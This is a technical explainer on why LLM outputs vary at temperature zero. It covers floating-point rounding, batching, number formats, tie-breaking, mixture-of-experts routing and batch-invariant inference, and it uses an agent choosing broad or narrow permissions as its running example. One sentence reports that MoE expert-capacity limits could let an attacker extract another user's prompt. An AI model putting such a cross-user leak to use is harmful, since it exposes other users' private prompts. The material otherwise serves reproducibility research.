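It is hard to say how often a tiny shift changes which tokens survive the cut during an agent's run. The running total has to fall very close to p, or two near-equal tokens have to lie on either side of the cut, and neither should be common at any one token. But a long run contains many tokens, and each draw affects the text that follows. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* warns that small differences in the set of candidates can compound over a long generation. The warning is about unstable training, but such differences have just as many steps to build up when an agent reasons at length before acting.

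## How rounding and batching change the scores

Rounding causes the tiny shifts that can move an option across a cut-off. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every addition, so a long sum can depend on the order of its terms. A language model adds a very large number of terms to compute each logit, and their order depends partly on how many other requests the server is processing.

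### Why the order of addition matters

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different totals for 1230, 4, 4 and 4, depending on the order in which it adds them. From left to right, 1230 + 4 makes 1234, which rounds back to 1230. The other two 4s are lost in the same way, so the total is 1230. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1230 and the second gives 8. Adding these makes 1238, which rounds to 1240. The exact total is 1242.

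Real computers work in binary and keep more digits, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Horace He that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. In Python, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The post also takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and adds them in 10,000 random orders, which produces 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. In mathematical terms, floating-point addition, the kind computers use for fractions, is not associative.

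A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the mantissa, which is enough for about seven decimal digits. FP16 and BF16 each use 16 bits. FP16 has 10 mantissa bits, enough for about three decimal digits. BF16 has only 7 because it uses more bits for the exponent, to cover the same range of magnitudes as FP32. Many operators run models in BF16 because it needs half the memory of FP32.

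BF16 rounding is coarse enough to affect a near-tie. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If "narrow" has a logit of 10 in the permission example, "broad" should have 10.1, but the nearest BF16 number is 10.125. Storing the two logits in BF16 would therefore widen the gap from 0.1 to 0.125, even if the order of addition stayed the same.

### Why other people's requests matter

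Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many processors that work in parallel. To keep these processors busy, a server handles several requests together in a batch. Requests join and leave between tokens, so the batch size keeps changing.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the number of requests can change the order in which a GPU adds four numbers, a, b, c and d. When a request runs alone, some of the GPU's processors would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum. One processor computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the GPU then adds the two results. When four requests run together, each processor can take whole requests and add each request's numbers from left to right. With the four numbers used earlier, a request would get 1240 when it runs alone and 1230 when it runs with three others.

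The same thing happens whenever a model combines many numbers into one, as in matrix multiplication and attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens. The software has several small GPU programs, called kernels, for each of these operations and picks a fast one for the current batch. Two kernels can add the same numbers in different orders.

Horace He argued that models give varying answers at temperature zero because the batch size changes with the server's load. Users cannot control who else is using the server, so its load looks random to them. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would repeat its output exactly. He expected the same problem on other kinds of chip. Many engineers had instead blamed the timing of parallel processors. If each processor adds its result to a running total when it finishes, the order of addition depends on which finishes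 first. Horace He argued that this plays no part in ordinary text generation, because the kernels it uses almost never add numbers that way. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add a request's numbers in the same order however requests are batched, all 1,000 texts were identical.

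Under greedy decoding, the split of 992 to 8 shows only how often the conditions on the server put each token in the lead. It does not mean that the model gave "Queens" a probability of 99.2%, and the two tokens could have been almost equally probable in every run.

This was one prompt on one model, but a larger experiment also suggests that load matters. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using greedy decoding at three levels of load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With standard software, the text changed between load levels on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Each model's accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points, so the scores alone would not have shown that more than a third of the texts had changed.

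An agent's prompt grows with every tool call, and servers often store their intermediate results for the earlier part to avoid recomputing them. Xin and colleagues explain that processing 100 tokens together and then 50 one at a time groups the numbers differently from processing all 150 together. Resuming from stored results can therefore also give an agent slightly different logits than processing the same history afresh.

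### How much the gap changes

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, directly measured how batching changes the gap. They ran fixed pieces of text through a model one at a time and recorded the five highest logits at each position. They then ran each piece alone again, as an identity control, to check that the scores did not vary between identical runs. In a third run, they processed the same pieces in batches and looked up the logits of the tokens recorded in the first run. The identity control produced no flips (changes in the leading token), so they could attribute the flips in the batched run to batching.

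Their most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, at 32,640 positions. This table compares running alone with running in a batch of 32, where σ is the typical change in the gap:

| Format | Mantissa bits | Smallest change seen in the gap | σ | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.0105 | 45 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |

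In BF16, about 1% of positions flipped. In both 16-bit formats, about half the changes in the gap were exactly zero, because the underlying error was smaller than one step of the format and disappeared in rounding. The rest were at least a full step.

The paper describes the perturbation as scaling "exactly" with the precision of the format. This holds well between FP16 and BF16, where the steps differ by a factor of 8 and σ by 7.9. Between FP32 and FP16, the step size, which is set by the format, grows by a factor of exactly 8,192, but σ grows by a factor of only about 870. FP32 has such fine steps that accumulated errors, rather than the size of a single step, determine how far the gap moves.

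Flips occurred only where the gap was small. In another FP16 run at the same number of positions, all 62 flips were at positions with gaps below 0.05. They made up about 4.4% of the 1,405 positions with gaps that small. None of the 1,158 positions with gaps between 0.05 and 0.1 flipped. The largest perturbation in that run was 0.086, so flips are probably possible above 0.05, but they would need an unusually large error at a position with such a gap.

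In BF16, rounding can flip choices with larger gaps. Half of the flips in a version of the model that the researchers fine-tuned on mathematics problems had gaps of at least 0.125, and the largest gap was 0.5. If these figures carried over to the permission agent, whose gap is 0.1, rounding probably wouldn't flip its choice in FP16 but could in BF16.

Even in BF16, σ is more than 20 times smaller than the noise from sampling at a temperature of 1, but rounding can still change how often a sampling agent picks each option. By the slope formula from the discussion of temperature, a typical BF16 change of 0.084 moves the probability by 2.1 percentage points at even odds and a temperature of 1. That is almost as much as the 2.5-point tilt from the preference itself. When the probability is 99%, the same change moves it by less than a tenth of a point.

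*Beyond Reproducibility* found that in four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the logits varied by similar amounts at all positions, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The variations were similar in size across the four models, across four versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and across chips from NVIDIA and Huawei. This makes it more plausible that measurements on a small model are informative about larger ones, though all of these models are much smaller than the leading hosted systems.

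### A small set of arithmetic paths

The GPU makes the same rounding errors every time if the text, batch shape, software and chip are all the same. These changes are not random in the way a sampler's draws are, though "noise" is a convenient name for them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore describe the perturbation as a small set of arithmetic paths. They still treat it statistically because a user cannot choose which path a request will follow.

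Their tests with different batch sizes support this description. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same standard deviation, maximum, share of zeros and number of flips, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. Across batches from 2 to 64, σ varied by only 3%. Of the nine possible predictors they tested, including position in the text and the model's uncertainty, only the number format changed σ by more than about 40%.

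*Beyond Reproducibility*, in contrast, found that variation grew as batches went from 2 to 16 requests, in all four models and on all the chips. The results may conflict because the two experiments measured different things. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared one fixed batch with a request running alone, while *Beyond Reproducibility* measured the spread over 50 runs alongside randomly chosen questions. Larger batches of varied questions could expose a request to more paths, even if each path changes the gap by a similar amount.

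Sometimes all the paths give the same result. In BF16 on one type of NVIDIA chip, batching changed the gap at about 54% of positions for 384-token texts in batches of 8 or 16 requests. It changed none in batches of 32, and none for 512-token texts at any of the three batch sizes. On Apple's graphics chips, the operation that had caused flips on NVIDIA chips gave identical results throughout.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call this accidental batch invariance and warn that it can mislead tests. A tester who used only 512-token texts would conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable, even though results for shorter texts might vary. An agent's prompt changes length at every step, so some steps in a run may be repeatable while others are not.

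Whether numerical variation comes from a few computation paths or from true randomness also matters when someone repeats an agent's run. Suppose the permission agent uses greedy decoding and its server has two paths for this prompt. The path used when the server is quiet scores "broad" slightly higher, and the other scores "narrow" higher. A hundred runs on a quiet night would all request the broad permission, and a hundred at a busy hour might all request the narrow one. The runs in each set would not be independent observations, and neither would a hundred runs that share a seed.

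### Training a model to have wider gaps

Rounding errors can only reverse small gaps, so one remedy is to train the model to have fewer of them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − g),

where g is the gap and m is a target margin. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. Below that, training pushes the model's two leading tokens apart, whichever of them is correct.

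They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured change in the gap, reasoning that the leading token's score could fall by that amount while the runner-up's rose by it. This seems to count the error twice, since a change in the gap already includes the movement of both tokens. Still, in four of the first six models they tried, doubling gave the largest reduction in vulnerable positions for each unit of lost predictive quality.

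The main test compared two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct fine-tuned on GSM8K, one with the penalty and one without. Without the penalty, 53.8% of 256 answers differed somewhere depending on whether the question was run alone or in a batch of 32. The penalty reduced this to 38.1% and the number of flips from 197 to 128. Accuracy on the full set of 1,319 questions also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

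The flips that remained still had a median gap of 0.125, because training leaves the hardware's errors as large as before. The benefit also didn't carry over to programming problems. All the training experiments used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, and three of the eight models did not follow the expected pattern.

This kind of training could have the unwelcome side effect of turning a weak preference into a firm one. In the permission example, the penalty would apply because the gap is only 0.1, and it would push "broad" further ahead because "broad" happens to be leading. The agent would become more repeatable because it would favour broad access more strongly. The experiments did not test choices between actions, so this is an inference from the formula.

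### Near-ties inside the model

Many large models also have near-ties before they produce any logits. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a router in each of these layers scores the experts and selects the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores at the cut-off, a rounding error can change which one is selected. The token then passes through a different subnetwork, which can change the final logits by much more than the original error.

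Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a model's routers choose different experts when the same text goes through two programs. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for running models, and then passed the answers through Megatron, a program for training them. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

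A token's probability also differed by more than a factor of two about ten times as often as in Qwen3-8B, a model without experts (a "dense" model). A factor of two shifts the logarithm of the probability by 0.69, compared with a gap of 0.1 in the permission example. When Ma and colleagues made Megatron reuse SGLang's expert choices, the differences shrank almost to the level of the dense model, so the routing probably caused most of the extra difference.

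Developers have adopted this remedy, known as router replay, because such mismatches can ruin a training run. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping reinforcement learning stable. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, extends it to whole multi-turn episodes. Replay makes training match an earlier run, but two users who send the same request to a server at different times can still get different results.

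The 10% figure doesn't measure the effect of batching, because it compares two different programs, which probably differ more in their arithmetic than one program does at two batch sizes. The load experiment by Xin and colleagues comes closer to measuring that effect. In it, the text changed on 60% of problems for the mixture-of-experts model and 37% for the dense one. This fits the idea that routing magnifies small errors, but the two models also differ in size and training. In separate tests that compared exact bits, batching and caching changed the dense model's scores in more cases than the mixture-of-experts model's.

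Some routing methods let requests affect each other without any rounding. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes limits on how many tokens from a batch each expert can process. When an expert is full, it skips further tokens, so a request's result can depend on what other users have sent. Neither more precise arithmetic nor a fixed order of addition would remove this dependence. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker could exploit it to extract another user's prompt. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes capacity limits to speed up models, and one of its variants drops later tokens once earlier ones have filled an expert.

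### The cost of batch-invariant software

A batch-invariant system gives a request identical logits whatever other requests the server is processing. It usually does this by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size, so it can't use the faster kernels that suit particular sizes. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 in Thinking Machines Lab's first version, and 42 with an improved attention kernel.

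Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that was 34% slower on average with its two faster attention kernels. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while the deterministic mode gave one. It also made sampling above temperature zero repeatable by using the Gumbel-max method with noise computed from each request's seed.

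The slowdown is often greater for larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues found that, for models spread over four GPUs, the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took on average between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as standard settings. For an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, they measured a slowdown of 39–49% in SGLang, much closer to what LMSYS had reported.

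Both groups built faster alternatives. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt by itself and then pad the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, so the fast kernels always add numbers in the same order. In one of their measurements, a step that took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels took 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with this method. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and fix only the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel is used. Their system took 4 to 17% longer per token than standard software. These figures come from each group's tests of its own research system.

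Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe another approach, MarginGate, which generates text with the fast kernels and recomputes a token in a fixed order only when the gap between the top two scores falls below a threshold. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it recomputed about 19% of tokens. Running everything in FP32 is simpler and produced no flips in their test, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computing time.

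vLLM now offers batch invariance as a setting, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still lists it as a beta feature. An earlier version of the feature required vLLM users to have NVIDIA's H100 generation of chips or newer. It now also works on older NVIDIA chips and on some from AMD and Intel, and there is a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. The developers have tested it on several mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Whoever runs the server has to switch it on, so developers who use a hosted model depend on the provider to do so.

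Even then, the guarantee covers only one hardware and software setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the chip, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model, because any of these can alter the arithmetic. An agent that has requested the narrow permission in every run could start requesting the broad one after its provider moves the same model to new hardware.

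## What greedy decoding does with a near-tie

Greedy decoding picks the highest-scored token without a random draw, whether that token leads by 0.001 or 10. In the permission example, where "broad" leads by 0.1, greedy decoding with exact arithmetic would request the broad permission every time. With floating-point arithmetic, the result depends on the size of the gap relative to σ, the typical change in the gap when the same input takes a different arithmetic path.

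If the gap is many times σ, greedy decoding picks the same token on every path. If the gap is close to σ or smaller, it picks one token on some paths and the other token on the rest. If rounding has made the two logits equal, the software breaks the tie with a fixed rule. The permission agent's gap was 0.1. In the batching experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, σ was close to that gap in BF16, at 0.084, and far below it in FP16, at 0.0105.

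### Exact ties

Rounding to BF16 easily produces exact ties. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so two logits in that range that differ by 0.02 usually round to the same number.

Most open inference software picks the highest logit with a function called argmax. Much of this software runs on the PyTorch library, whose argmax returns the position of the first maximum when several values tie, according to the documentation page *torch.argmax*. A token's position is its number in the vocabulary, so argmax picks the tied token with the lowest number. vLLM uses PyTorch's argmax for greedy requests. It converts the logits to FP32 first, but this can't separate two logits that BF16 has already rounded to the same number. NVIDIA's *argmax* documents the same rule for a separate library.

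The mathematics doesn't require argmax to return the first of several equal values. In the forum thread *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a PyTorch 1.6 user found that it returned the position of the last of four equal values. Another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. An operator who upgraded then could have reversed the outcome of exact ties without changing the model.

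A token's number is fixed and unrelated to the merits of the option it names. If "narrow" has a lower number than "broad", greedy decoding turns every exact tie between them into a narrow request, in every repository and on every run. Sampling would split the same ties evenly. A tester who saw only the greedy choices could mistake this effect of token numbering for a preference in the model.

### How rounding can remove a preference

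Rounding can also erase a real preference at a particular decision. If "narrow" has a logit of 20.07 and "broad" has 20.17, both round to 20.125, because BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The agent then requests the narrow permission if "narrow" has the lower token ID.

If the logits are 20.00 and 20.10 instead, they round to 20.00 and 20.125, which widens the gap slightly, and the agent requests the broad permission. The original gap is 0.1 in both cases, and only the position of the scores relative to the grid differs. If scores fall evenly across the grid, rounding at this step size erases a gap of 0.1 in 20% of contexts and a gap of 0.02 in 84%. FP16 numbers in this range are only 0.0156 apart, so rounding to FP16 would erase neither gap.

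### The same model in BF16 and FP16

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how often the choice of number format changes greedy output. They ran each prompt in BF16 and in FP16 on the same chip, one prompt at a time. Repeated runs within a format matched exactly, so any difference came from the format.

Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different texts across six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics and programming problems. The 100% comes from Qwen-based models whose internal values became unstable in FP16 and sometimes stopped being valid numbers, so it is weak evidence about near-ties. The other models produced different texts for 49% to 82% of prompts.

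The most detailed results come from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K. The two formats gave different texts on 59 of them. The researchers recorded the gap at the first token that differed, and at comparable positions in the 41 answers that matched. The gap was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 cases, so the median for the differing answers was zero. The paper's tables list it as zero, although its summary figure puts it at about 0.00001. The median gap in the matching answers was about 5.9. The average gap was 0.015 over all 59 cases, or about 0.03 over the 29 that were not exact ties, which is still small enough for rounding to reverse.

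When two tokens tie exactly in BF16, greedy decoding picks the lower-numbered one. FP16 has three more bits of precision, so it can often separate them. The texts diverge only if the higher-numbered token scores higher in FP16. Otherwise both formats pick the same token and the tie goes unnoticed, so BF16 ties were probably more common than the 30 recorded cases suggest.

Rounding errors inside the network were about as large in the matching answers as in the differing ones. The two groups differed in the size of the gap. According to Du and colleagues, a flip happens exactly when rounding raises some other token, relative to the leader, by more than that token trailed. They estimate that changing the format typically moves a logit by 0.026 and the difference between two logits by about 0.037. They warn that the errors are neither normally distributed nor independent, so the second figure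 is rough. That figure is a little under half the BF16 value of σ from the batching experiment, which used another model and compared batch sizes instead of formats.

In models not based on Qwen, the first difference typically appeared 34 to 50 tokens into the answer. The two models tested on harder mathematics problems gave answers three to four times as long, but these did not diverge noticeably more often.

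Different outputs can still lead to the same result. Qwen2.5-3B wrote different code in BF16 and FP16 on 74% of 164 programming problems, but whether the code passed its tests changed on only four. The model's results were less stable in mathematics. It solved 27 of 100 problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 problems were solved in only one format.

### Recomputing only the close choices

Using the same tie-breaking rule in both formats did not make them agree more often. Du and colleagues rounded all the logits to the nearest 0.001 and chose the lower-numbered token in a tie, but agreement on the mathematics problems stayed at 41%. This was because the FP16 scores were different and usually not tied.

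Recomputing the scores worked better. Whenever the gap fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps, the researchers repeated the final layer's calculation in FP32. This raised agreement from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. In BF16, the smallest nonzero gap between logits of ordinary size is far larger than 0.001, so this threshold mostly detects exact ties. The recomputation ran in 30 of the 59 differing answers, the same number that began with an exact tie, and made 22 of them match.

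Recomputing only the two leading tokens gave the same agreement as recomputing the whole vocabulary. Recomputing the final layer at every step lowered agreement slightly, to 60%, and took about two and a half times as long. Extending FP32 to the operation just before the final layer reduced agreement to 44%. Du and colleagues explain that the extra recomputation creates new differences by shifting scores at positions where the formats already agreed.

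The method gave no benefit in batches of eight, where a change in the order of addition matters more than the format. It also failed on the unstable Qwen-based model, where none of 100 answers matched, with or without it. For Qwen2.5-3B, it raised agreement by 3 percentage points on one NVIDIA chip and by 20 on another.

Recomputation had another limit with FP8, an 8-bit format that some operators use to save memory. The version tested has only 3 mantissa bits. When the researchers used FP8 throughout the model, 90% of answers differed from BF16. Recomputation recovered one percentage point, because most of the error came from earlier layers. When they used FP8 only in the final layer, the median gap where answers first differed was 0.0625 in one model and 0.125 in another. These are the distances between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32, so many of these flips probably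 began with two tokens one step apart. A threshold of 0.001 missed almost all of the flips, but with a threshold of 0.25, TinyLlama's answers matched completely.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, set themselves a stricter goal. Their system, which recomputes tokens with small gaps in a fixed order, had to produce exactly the same complete text whether a request ran alone or in a batch. They raised the threshold until every answer in their tests on mathematics problems matched:

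| Model | Steps that flipped | Gap threshold needed | Steps checked | Added time | Added time if every step is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36% | 1 | 4.9% | 9% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 4 | 18.6% | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 4 | 15.1% | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 8 | 29.2% | 50% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 16 | 49.5% | 85% | 72% |

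The share of steps that flipped counts only positions before the first difference, since the two texts are not comparable after that. The system checked roughly 14 to 44 steps for every one that flipped, depending on the model. For the last model, checking half the steps took longer than checking all of them. The prototype may exaggerate this slowdown, because it had to regenerate text after each correction.

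The thresholds are so high because one missed flip changes the rest of the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 required checks at only 4.1% of steps and made 97.5% of answers match. Raising the match rate to 100% took a threshold of 4 and more than four times as many checks. If the system had known where the flips would occur, about one correction per answer would have been enough for this model.

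The thresholds also show that σ is a poor measure of the worst case. Chu and colleagues compared the 50 highest logits with and without batching and recorded the largest change among them. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was typically 0.33 but reached 0.91, and for Qwen2.5-7B it reached 4.2. A gap several times σ is therefore safe at almost every step, but a rare large error can still flip one of the thousands of tokens an agent may write.

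### From a gap to a frequency

The logistic formula for sampling has a counterpart for greedy decoding. Let e be the change in the gap when a request takes a different arithmetic path. The leading option stays ahead as long as g + e is above zero. If e averages zero and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then e/σ follows the standard normal distribution, and the probability that the leader wins is

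p = P(e > −g) = P(e/σ > −g/σ) = Φ(g/σ).

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and the last step works because the distribution is symmetric. The ratio g/σ has the same role as g/T in the sampling formula. For gaps well below σ, the curve is close to the straight line

p ≈ 1/2 + 0.4g/σ.

With the values of σ from the batching experiment, the formula gives these shares for the leading option:

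| Gap | Sampling at a temperature of 1 | Greedy, BF16 | Greedy, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 54.7% | 83.0% |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 88.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the permission example, greedy decoding in BF16 would request the broad permission on about 88% of paths. A tester would see that rate only if the runs covered many serving conditions.

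The formula is approximate because rounding errors come in steps, and about half of the measured BF16 changes in the gap were exactly zero. The effect is largest at an exact tie, where the formula gives each option 50%. Suppose half of the other paths leave the tie unchanged and the rest are equally likely to favour either option. Greedy decoding then picks the lower-numbered token in all of the unbroken ties and half of the broken ones, or 75% in total. Under the formula, a gap of about 0.057 would give the same 75%, so token numbering can influence a choice as much as a small preference.

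The FP16 flips are a rough check on the formula. If gaps of every size between 0 and 0.05 were equally common, the formula would predict flips at about 8% of the positions in that range. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed 4.4% in one FP16 run. The formula is therefore accurate enough to show whether a gap is safe, but not to predict exact flip frequencies.

### Background temperature

A user of a hosted model can't measure σ, because the provider doesn't show how the logits change with the server's load. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) proposed a measure, background temperature, that needs only the model's answers. It is the sampling temperature at which an otherwise repeatable system would vary as much as the system being measured does at temperature zero, on average across serving conditions.

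No perfectly repeatable version of a hosted model is available for comparison, so Messina and Scotta used a small open model on their own machine. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the local model 32 times on each question at many temperatures between 0 and 1. At zero it must always repeat itself.
2. For each question and temperature, record the share of runs that gave the most common answer.
3. Run the hosted model 100 times on each question at a temperature of zero and record the same share.
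4. Find the local temperature at which the spread of these shares across questions is closest to the hosted model's.

They first tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano on 200 questions, with answers limited to 32 tokens. The closest match was a temperature of 0.05 with one local model and 0.10 with another, so they reported the average, 0.075. They then tested three more models on 30 of the questions and obtained 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer to each question all 100 times.

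Sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81T, so numerical noise of size σ should roughly resemble a temperature of σ/1.81. With σ from the batching experiment, this is about 0.046 for BF16 and 0.006 for FP16. The BF16 figure lies within the range of 0 to 0.075 that Messina and Scotta found. The match supports only the order of magnitude, because σ comes from a half-billion-parameter model and the providers have not disclosed how they ran the four hosted models.

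Messina and Scotta present their results as a pilot, and the short answers are a serious limitation. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the answers began to differ only after 102 tokens, so a 32-token test on that prompt would have given a background temperature of zero. So the result for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't show that its longer answers would also repeat.

The estimate also depends on the local model, as the twofold difference for GPT-4.1 nano shows. Even the best match was imperfect, with a distance of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (completely different ones). The method also can't separate rounding from other causes of variation, such as a provider that ignores the temperature setting.

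A system with a background temperature of 0.05 can behave differently from a sampler set to 0.05. The two may vary equally over many days, but in one quiet hour on the server, the system may repeat the same output exactly.

### Hosted and local models

The preprint *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments across eight models and five providers, all with greedy decoding and fixed seeds. Hosted models reproduced their own output exactly 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines. In tests with several turns of conversation or retrieved documents, one model produced no exact matches in 50 runs.

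This difference fits the explanation based on arithmetic paths. A local model often handles one request at a time on one chip, so it follows the same path on every run. The models in the experiments by Du and colleagues did the same within each format. A hosted request may take a different path each time. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* likewise attributes the variation to the complexity of production systems rather than to cloud hosting itself. Some of the variation could also come from ordinary sampling, if any of the providers ignored the temperature setting.

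In the preprint, the varying outputs also had nearly the same meaning, scoring above 0.97 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. This is reassuring for summaries and explanations but less so for agents. Two long outputs that differ only in requesting "broad" or "narrow" access would probably also score high, but the agent would end up with very different permissions.

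## From one token to a whole decision

The permission agent usually writes reasoning before it names a permission, and that reasoning can itself contain many near-ties. Sampling or rounding settles each one, and a single different token changes the text the model uses to compute every later score.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that such a difference can then affect later steps through the agent's loop of actions and results. In one of their examples, a data agent writes a database query that selects only customers whose status is "active", or one that also accepts "pending". The two queries differ by a few tokens, but the agent works with different data from then on.

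Most changed tokens affect much less than the whole decision. Two runs can differ in wording ("so" or "thus"), in route (the considerations, steps or tools they go through), or in the final action (such as which permission the agent requests). Runs often take different routes to the same action because the task and instructions remain in the prompt and still favour it.

A small gap doesn't show which of these differences will follow. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that models are often very unsure which of two near-synonyms to use, such as "company" and "company's". To find the tokens that matter, the paper continues the text several times from each candidate and compares where the continuations end.

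### Adding up the paths

Let r be the whole reasoning text that a model writes in context x before it acts. The probability of action A is then

p(A | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(A | x, r),

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model could write. The first factor is the probability of that text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second is the probability that the model chooses A after writing it. Nobody can compute this sum directly. By Hydari and Iqbal's count, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of just 20 tokens. In practice, a tester runs the agent many times and counts.

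The sum shows that a decision can be a near-tie even when the gap at the final token is large. Suppose half of the permission agent's reasoning texts make "broad" 99% likely at the final token, and the other half make it 1% likely. The agent requests the broad permission in 50% of runs, but the final gap is about 4.6 in every run. Rounding would almost never flip that token, so noise settles the choice earlier in the text.

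### Two openings

Suppose the agent opens its reasoning with "The user" in 52% of runs and with "This repository" in 48%. After "The user", it tends to think about what the user may ask for next, and it requests the broad permission 95% of the time. After "This repository", it thinks about the one file and requests the broad permission 10% of the time. Overall, the broad permission comes up in

0.52 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.10 = 0.542,

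or 54% of runs.

At a temperature of 0.2, the gap between the openings grows from ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, to 0.08/0.2, or 0.4, so the agent opens with "The user" in 59.9% of runs. If the final choice is a single token, the lower temperature also raises the 95% chance of requesting the broad permission to almost 100% and lowers the 10% chance to almost zero, so the agent requests it in about 60% of runs. Under greedy decoding without rounding noise, the agent always opens with "The user" and always requests the broad permission.

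The table compares these results with what the two-option formula would predict from the overall figure of 54.2%.

| Temperature | Opens with "The user" | Requests broad | Two-option formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.05 | 83.2% | 83.2% | 96.7% |
| Greedy, no rounding noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula fails because temperature acts on one token at a time, and an action reached through reasoning has no logit of its own. Working back from 54.2% gives an apparent gap of 0.17, but no step in the run has that gap. The 0.08 gap between the openings limits the agent's consistency. It is about the size of a typical BF16 perturbation in the batching experiment (0.084). By the normal approximation used for greedy decoding, rounding would leave "The user" ahead on about 83% of arithmetic paths, so even a greedy agent would request the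 broad permission only that often.

The two-option formula can also get the direction of the change wrong. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and always leads to the broad permission, while three others have 20% each and always lead to the narrow one. At a temperature of 1, the agent requests the broad permission in 40% of runs. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 0.16 for the broad permission and a total of 0.12 for the narrow one. The share of broad requests therefore rises to 57%, whereas the formula predicts a fall to 31%. Under greedy decoding, the share is 100%. Changing the temperature can reverse which of two actions an agent usually takes, even though it cannot reverse which of two tokens is more likely, because low temperatures favour the single most likely text over an action that many different texts lead to.

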